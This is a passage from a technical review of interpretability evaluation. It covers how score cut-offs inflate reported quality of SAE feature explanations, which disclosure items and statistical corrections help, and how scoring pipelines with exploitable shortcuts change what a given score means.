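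In reply, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* that searching the whole brain with a strict cut-off is a valid way to locate correlations. They accepted that this method overstates the size of the correlations, but estimated from Vul and colleagues' own data that the excess was only about 0.12. That estimate compares studies that used independent data with studies that did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Yarkoni (2009), also replying, attributed the inflation mainly to small samples in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, because with few participants only a large overestimate can pass a strict cut-off.

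Both replies also apply to explanations. A cut-off can be a good way to find well-explained features even if it is a bad way to measure how well they are explained. Using more test passages, the equivalent of more participants, would shrink the inflation even if a study still averaged only what passed. The excess may also be smaller for explanations, at least where the test uses hundreds of passages per feature. But neither reply justifies treating the selected average as an estimate of the true value, and researchers can use a cut-off to search for features without publishing that average.

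### Filtering for a catalogue

A cut-off is most justified when people look explanations up. Someone who searches a catalogue for a feature about zinc sees a few entries and acts on them, and a wrong entry can waste days of work.

Filtering also saves money. Jedryszek and Crook paid $28.76 to run the intruder test on 141 features. They estimate that testing all 2,048 features in the SAE would cost about $420, while testing only the stable ones would cost $43. For an SAE with millions of features, a saving like this could determine whether a catalogue gets made.

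However, two filters with similar hit rates can leave very different catalogues, and a filter can lose the entries that people want. Of the 17 features that passed the intruder test, five were specific to functional sites, such as the places where a protein binds zinc. The stability filter would have kept nine of the 17 but only one of those five. Selecting features mostly active on a single amino acid would have kept 14, including four of the five, without needing a second SAE. Jedryszek and Crook found that rule by looking at these same features, so it may do less well elsewhere.

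If the zinc feature that scored 0.42 is missing from the catalogue, a biologist may conclude that the model has one fewer such feature than it does. Listing it with its score lets the biologist look at the examples and decide. It therefore seems better to apply the cut-off only to the default view and keep the other entries available, which also preserves the scores needed for a full-sample mean.

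### What to disclose

Van der Ben and colleagues offer a five-field checklist for studies that report explanation scores: the corpus, how many active examples the study used and how it chose them, the number of independent draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. Each field corresponds to something they varied in their experiments. They did not vary score cut-offs, and the checklist has no field for cut-offs, the number of candidate explanations, or the scorer. A study could therefore complete every field without disclosing that its reported average covers only the highest-scoring 1% of its explanations.

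The list below would fill most of that gap. It is an inference from the evidence on selection, not an adopted standard. Most items require only numbers a study already has.

- The cut-off, and when the authors chose it. A cut-off chosen after looking at the scores can be the one that makes the preferred method look best. If the authors tried other samples or designs first, they should describe those too, because nothing in the final data will reveal them.
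- The number of features at every stage, from the whole SAE to the final average. This prevents readers from taking a result about common or strongly active features for a result about all of them. It should include features that were too rare to score, and every percentage should come with its denominator.
- The full-sample mean and the distribution of scores. These prevent a good minority from passing for the typical case. The distribution can also expose a faulty scorer. In an early trial, Jedryszek and Crook noticed that every feature scored close to chance, and they found that a limit of 16 tokens on Claude's answers was to blame. On 20 features with an obvious pattern, raising the limit to 512 lifted the accuracy from 0.17 to 0.97. Where scoring everything is too expensive, a random sample is enough.
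- The retained mean on fresh scoring. Without it, luck in the first scoring counts as quality.
- The number of candidates or rounds of revision per feature, for every method in a comparison. Otherwise a method can win because it had more attempts. The result for a single attempt is a useful addition, as is the rule for deciding when to stop.
- The score of every explanation, including those that failed, in a file that others can download. This prevents a study's choice of cut-off from being final. Chen could estimate the average for GPT-2 XL's neurons because OpenAI had released the poor explanations along with the good ones.

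## Comparing studies that used different cut-offs

Suppose one study uses detection to score explanations from method A, and another uses it to score explanations from method B. A's scores average 0.65 and B's average 0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. The first study reports only explanations that scored at least 0.70, and the second only those that scored at least 0.80. If the scores are normally distributed, the first study reports an average of 0.80 from 37% of A's explanations, and the second reports 0.87 from 9% of B's. B therefore looks better by 0.07, although its average across all explanations is 0.05 lower.

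The cut-offs raise A's average by 0.15 and B's by 0.27. The 0.12 difference between these increases is more than twice the real difference between the methods, so it reverses their ranking. Whether readers can recover the correct ranking depends on what the studies published.

### When the individual scores are available

If both studies released every score, a reader can compare the full-sample means, 0.65 and 0.60. With 250 features per study, that difference is nearly four standard errors. With 50, it is less than two, so it could be due to chance.

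Some studies release scores only for the explanations they kept. The first study's file would then start at 0.70 and the second's at 0.80, so a reader could apply a cut-off of 0.80 to both but not 0.70. At 0.80, A correctly ranks above B, but their retained means are almost equal, at 0.879 and 0.870. A strict cut-off limits the retained scores to a narrow range, so nearly all of A's advantage appears in the retained share, which is 16% for A and 9% for B.

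Keeping the same share of each method's explanations shows the difference more clearly. The best 9% of explanations average 0.92 for A and 0.87 for B, which matches the original gap of 0.05. This calculation also requires the number of features each study explained, because a file of retained scores doesn't show how many explanations missed the cut-off.

| Comparison | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
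| As published | 0.80, from 37% | 0.87, from 9% |
| All explanations | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Scores of at least 0.80 | 0.88, from 16% | 0.87, from 9% |
| Best 9% of each | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Largest share that averages 0.80 | 38% | 22% |

Researchers who study systems that may decline to answer use both of the last two comparisons. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, reports the error rate when the system answers 80% and 90% of questions. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, fixes a target error rate and compares how many cases each method can keep. It then measures the error rate and the share of cases kept on held-out data, the equivalent of fresh scoring. The second approach suits someone building a catalogue, who usually knows what quality the entries need and wants as many of them as possible.

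Comparing methods by keeping the same share of explanations from each is fair only for that share, because methods can differ in spread as well as in average. Suppose method C has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20. A cut-off of 0.80 keeps 16% of the explanations from both A and C, and the kept explanations average 0.905 for C and 0.879 for A. If a reader keeps the top 60% of each instead, A has the higher average, at 0.747 compared with 0.729 for C. The order changes when the share kept is 38%.

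C's lead at the strict end may also be luck. Suppose both methods' underlying scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, and C's measured scores are more spread out only because its test was noisier, with a noise standard deviation of 0.16 compared with 0.09 for A. Reliability is then 0.64 for A and 0.36 for C. On fresh scoring, A's best 16% would average 0.80 and C's would average 0.71. Using a common cut-off or a common share favours methods with noisier measurements, so comparing studies with different numbers of test passages requires fresh scores even if the studies used the same cut-off.

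### Comparing whole curves

The ranking of methods can change with the share of explanations kept, so it is safer to plot quality against that share. The curves for A and C would cross at 38%, and readers could see which method is better for their purpose. At 100%, the height of each curve is the full-sample mean.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) uses curves of this kind for models that withhold a prediction when they can't explain it well. Its explanations list how much each input contributed to a single prediction rather than describing features, but the evaluation would work for either. The paper compares a filter called REX with four others at 25 rejection rates, from 1% to 25%, and plots the percentage of low-quality explanations among those each filter accepted and among those it rejected. At each rate, all the filters reject the same number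 of explanations, so none can look better by being stricter. The curve for the rejected group also shows whether a filter throws away many good explanations.

The curves are only as reliable as the measure of quality used to draw them. In tests on five standard datasets, an explanation counted as good if it was faithful to the model, stable and plausible, and REX ranked good explanations above bad ones 67% to 99% of the time. But REX also receives the measurements of faithfulness and stability as inputs, so it shares some of its errors with the quality measure it is tested against. In a separate test, people rated explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot in football will score. REX ranked good explanations above bad ones 64% of the time in that test, against 53% for the next best filter. Noise in the human ratings probably explains some of the drop, but the second test is more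 relevant to someone reading a filtered average.

These curves also stop at a rejection rate of 25%, while the studies of A and B had rejection rates of 63% and 91%. A curve for feature explanations would have to cover nearly the whole range of rejection rates.

The usual area under each curve, which summarizes a plot of the error rate among accepted cases in a single number, gives too much weight to a few cases. For example, suppose that only one of 100 explanations is bad and that it has the highest score. A study that keeps only the top explanation has an error rate of 100%, one that keeps the top two has a rate of 50%, and so on. The average over all 100 possible cut-offs is 5.2%, although only 1% of the explanations are bad. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the accepted failures by all cases instead of by the accepted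 ones, which gives 1% at every cut-off in this example.

The new area has a simple formula. If p is the fraction of explanations that are good, and q is the probability that a random good explanation scores higher than a random bad one, then

area = (1 − q) × p × (1 − p) + (1 − p)² / 2

A lower area is better, but the area can mislead anyone comparing explainers because it depends both on how many explanations are good and on how well the scores identify them. An explainer with 60% good explanations and a q of 0.6 has an area of 0.176, while one with 50% good explanations and a q of 0.9 has an area of 0.150. The second has the lower area and would make the better catalogue after filtering, even though the first writes good explanations more often.

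*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) compares two confidence measures taken from the same system's output. In one test, one measure did better on area while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a 10% operating point, though neither difference was statistically clear. So the area can't replace a comparison at the cut-off that someone intends to use.

### When a study gives only the retained mean and share

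A paper without a score file may still report what share of its explanations passed. The full-sample mean is then

k × R + (1 − k) × D

where k is the retained share, R is the retained mean and D is the unknown average of the discarded explanations. D has to lie between the lowest possible score and the cut-off, which gives bounds on the full-sample mean.

The earlier study used a cut-off of 0.80 and kept 16% of its explanations, which had a mean score of 0.879. The full-sample mean would be 0.14 if every discarded explanation scored 0, and 0.81 if they all scored just below 0.80. If no discarded explanation scored below 0.5, the nominal chance level for detection, the full-sample mean would be at least 0.56.

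That assumption fails in the normal example, where 16% of the scores are below 0.5. Some real explanations also do worse than chance because they point to the wrong passages. But the lower bound of 0.56 only requires the discarded explanations to average at least 0.5, which is much more plausible.

The bounds are 0.30 to 0.74 for method A and 0.08 to 0.81 for method B. If the discarded explanations average 0.5 or more, the bounds narrow to 0.61 to 0.74 for A and 0.53 to 0.81 for B. The two ranges still overlap, so a reader can't tell which method is better, and the published figures no longer look like evidence for B.

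The width of the bounds is (1 − k) times the distance from the lowest plausible average to the cut-off, so they are useful mainly when a study discards little. Suppose one study keeps 90% of its explanations above 0.50 and reports 0.76, while another keeps 20% above 0.65 and reports 0.78. If the discarded explanations average at least 0, the first full-sample mean is at least 0.684 and the second is at most 0.676. The first method is better on these samples despite its lower published average, and this conclusion needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Simulation scores can in principle be as low as −1, so their bounds are wider.

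### Fitting a normal curve to what is left

Readers who want a single estimate instead of bounds have to assume a distribution. If the scores are normal, the retained share fixes z, the distance of the cut-off from the mean in standard deviations. Two equations then give the standard deviation s and the full-sample mean m from the cut-off c and the retained mean R:

s = (R − c) / (L(z) − z)

m = c − s × z

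Suppose a study keeps the 16% of explanations that score above 0.80, and their mean score is 0.879. Then z is 1 and L(z) is 1.525, which gives a standard deviation s of 0.15 and a mean m of 0.65 for all the explanations before the cut-off. This is the correct value of m. A change of 0.01 in the mean of the kept scores moves the estimate of m by about 0.02, which is tolerable.

The assumption of normality matters much more. Suppose most features were impossible to explain and a few were easy, so the 84% of explanations that failed all scored close to chance, averaging 0.50. The share that passed and their mean score would be the same, but the full-sample mean would be 0.56 instead of 0.65. That error is nearly twice the difference between A and B, and readers could not detect it from the two published numbers.

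Without the retained share, the fit becomes very sensitive to small errors. A reader has to assume the standard deviation and find the overall mean that would produce the retained mean. For the same study, the estimate is 0.75 if the assumed standard deviation is 0.12, 0.65 if it is 0.15, and 0.53 if it is 0.18. Even if 0.15 is correct, a change of 0.01 in the retained mean moves the estimate by about 0.05. An average over 50 retained explanations has a standard error of about 0.01, so sampling error alone could hide or create the whole difference between A and B.

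Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, show how extreme the correction for a cut-off can be when it is based on a single result. They consider a test statistic with a standard deviation of 1 that researchers publish only if it is at least 1.96. Fitting a truncated normal distribution to a published value of 5.0 gives an estimated true value of 4.996, which is a negligible correction. The estimate is 2.52 for a published value of 3.0, but −22.9 for 2.0, because when a normal distribution with a very low mean does produce a publishable value, that value is usually just above the cut-off. They call this last estimate unreasonable and conclude only that a published value of 2.0 is compatible with almost any true value below it.

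The truncated fit can even be worse than no correction. In simulations in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (Perry and Witten, 2026), it had a larger average error than the uncorrected value when the true effect was small. It was less biased, but its estimates varied enough to outweigh the reduction in bias. A correction would matter most for small effects, since they need the most luck to pass the cut-off.

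A study that publishes only a retained mean can't be compared with others. If the retained mean is 0.87, the full-sample mean could be anywhere from nearly 0, if almost all explanations failed the cut-off, to 0.87, if they all passed. Knowing the cut-off doesn't narrow this range.

### Corrections for selected results

Statisticians have recently developed several better corrections for results that someone selected for being high. They all need data from before the selection.

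Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct the scores at the top of public rankings of language models. Their method starts from a table with every model's result on every task, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random set of tasks from the table, with repeats allowed and fewer tasks than the benchmark has.
2. Rank the models again on those tasks and find the new winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
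4. Average this difference over thousands of draws, and scale it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks.

The result estimates how much luck usually adds to the top score, and Xu and colleagues subtract it from the leader's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, this lowers the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

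The researchers checked the method by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half, choosing a winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73.

The method would suit best-of-N selection, with a feature's candidate explanations in place of the models and the test passages in place of the tasks. A study would have to test all candidates on the same passages and keep the scorer's answer for each candidate on each passage. The method's theory assumes a large number of tasks, while many detection tests have 20 passages. Xu and colleagues warn that the method may overcorrect when the real differences between candidates are about as large as the noise, which is likely for six descriptions of one feature. The method would not work directly for a cut-off applied across features, because each feature has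 its own passages.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, give confidence intervals for the top few candidates. Older methods that condition on which candidates won can produce very wide intervals when the runners-up are close. In one of their comparisons, these intervals were about six times as long as the new ones. Bakshi and colleagues avoid this by adding a little randomness to the selection, so that higher-scoring candidates are more likely to win but a close runner-up sometimes does. Because they know the exact probability of each choice, they can correct the intervals for the selection.

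Their method requires the score of every candidate, an estimate of how the errors in those scores vary together, and a random selection step that researchers build in beforehand, so it can't correct a published study that used an ordinary cut-off. Its guarantee holds for the particular winners, which matters to someone who wants to rely on one explanation of one feature. A weaker guarantee that holds on average over all possible winners would be enough for comparing the average quality of whichever explanations win.

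Perry and Witten's method needs only p-values, such as those from testing whether each explanation beats chance. In the simplest version, the researcher takes two copies of the square root of each p-value, picks one by coin toss, and multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1. If the explanation is no better than chance, the two numbers are independent, so the researcher can select on the first and test with the second, almost as if there had been two experiments. But the random step will sometimes select an explanation that an ordinary cut-off would have rejected, so the researcher also needs the p-values of the rejected explanations.

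*Valuing Winners* compared several methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and found that none was always best. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting was the least biased way to estimate the winner's own true value. In cross-fitting, researchers choose a winner on one half of the data and score it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. When one treatment was clearly better, the uncorrected score was best, because the right treatment nearly always won and luck added little to its score. Candidate explanations of the same feature are probably more often similar in quality than clearly different. Cross-fitting is also easy to apply to them, since it only requires splitting the test passages in two.

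Even if these corrections worked perfectly, they would not make the studies of A and B comparable, because they estimate how good the selected explanations really are, and a stricter cut-off does select better explanations. With a reliability of 0.5 in both studies, removing all the luck would lower A's average from 0.80 to 0.727 and B's from 0.87 to 0.735, leaving B slightly ahead. The correction would restore the right order only if reliability were below about 0.43, and B's lead would be larger if the scores were more reliable. Comparing the two studies requires a common cut-off or a common share as well as a correction for luck.

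### Equal cut-offs on different pipelines

Comparing the studies at a common cut-off still requires a score of 0.80 to mean the same thing in both. Van der Ben and colleagues warn that differences between papers may come from the scoring procedure rather than the SAEs. In the example, a procedure that added 0.05 to every score would cancel A's whole advantage.

Chen's study of shortcuts in scoring data shows how such differences arise. The middle-token rule beat the language models on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs with a score of 0.979. Chen also tested a rule that only counts the marks. In an active passage, the pipeline marks every token with at least 30% of the maximum activity, but it sets the number of marks in an inactive passage by counting all the active tokens, however weak. Inactive passages therefore have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active passages, and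 the counting rule scores 0.969.

Other pipelines have different shortcuts. In newer runs on Neuronpedia for a Gemma model, the passages are longer and the strongest activity can be anywhere, so the rule about the middle token scores only 0.552. The counting rule still reaches 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, though this comes from just 12 features. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres the passages by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive passages, so a rule that looks only at that position scores 0.978. In all three pipelines, a rule that doesn't read the explanation can therefore score higher than 0.80 on fuzzing.

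Some of these numbers depend on marks that Chen had to rebuild by inferring which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. An error in that inference would affect only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. If those positions were random, the middle-token rule would beat the language models in only 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not clearly more than half. The counting rule doesn't use the positions, so its 0.969 is more reliable.

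The evidence that the language models did not follow the middle-token rule is weak, because only 16 items per scorer could distinguish following the rule from reading the explanation. The models tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was accurate, and Chen does not establish whether they used the number of marks.

Chen directly measured how much the level of simulation scores changes when the explanations stay the same. The scores came from Jev, a small open model (Llama-3.1-8B) and, for OpenAI's neurons, the original GPT-4 predictions.

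| Test text | Explanations | Jev | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's stored passages | 49 SAE features | 0.478 | 0.386 | not tested |
| Passages cut at random positions | The same 49 features | 0.331 | 0.194 | not tested |
| OpenAI's scoring passages | 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.160 |

With Jev as the scorer, 44 of the 49 features scored higher on the stored passages. Changing both the text and the scorer lowers the average score for the same explanations from 0.478 to 0.194, so a cut-off of 0.30 would be well below average in the first setting and well above it in the second. The stored passages are 17 tokens long and a fifth of them are inactive, while the other passages are mostly 64 tokens long and half of them come from random places in the text.

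That mix of passages affects what a simulation score rewards. A scorer can do well by knowing which passages are active or by knowing which tokens within a passage are active, and Chen separates the two:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − h²) + r_b × η × h

Here r_w is the correlation between predicted and true activity within passages, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the fraction of the variation in true activity that lies between passages, and h² is the same fraction for the predictions. A scorer that gives every token in a passage the same value has no within-passage part, so it can score at most η.

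On OpenAI's passages, which combine the most active ones with random ones, η averages 0.288. That is higher than GPT-4's score of 0.160, so even a score of 0.25 there doesn't necessarily reflect any knowledge of which tokens are active. On the randomly cut passages, η averages 0.166, and most of Jev's score of 0.331 comes from within passages. The two tests share a name and a formula, but they give different weight to telling passages apart and to identifying active tokens within them. Jev's lead of 0.037 over GPT-4 on OpenAI's neurons, for example, comes mostly from telling passages apart.

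Chen recommends publishing every explanation score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. This shows whether a test can support any conclusion, but subtracting the rule's score would not put two pipelines' scores on the same scale. On the stored passages, predicting activity only on the middle token gives a simulation score of about 0.72. The difference would therefore be negative for both Jev and Llama, although both clearly use the explanations on other text.

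The only sure way to compare the two studies is to score both sets of explanations with the same scorer on the same kind of passages. If that is too expensive, a reader could rescore a few dozen of one study's explanations with the other study's pipeline and adjust the cut-off by the average change in score. This adjustment would be right on average but not for every feature, since the features did not rank in exactly the same order on Chen's two kinds of text. Some explanations would pass in one pipeline and fail in the other whatever the cut-off.
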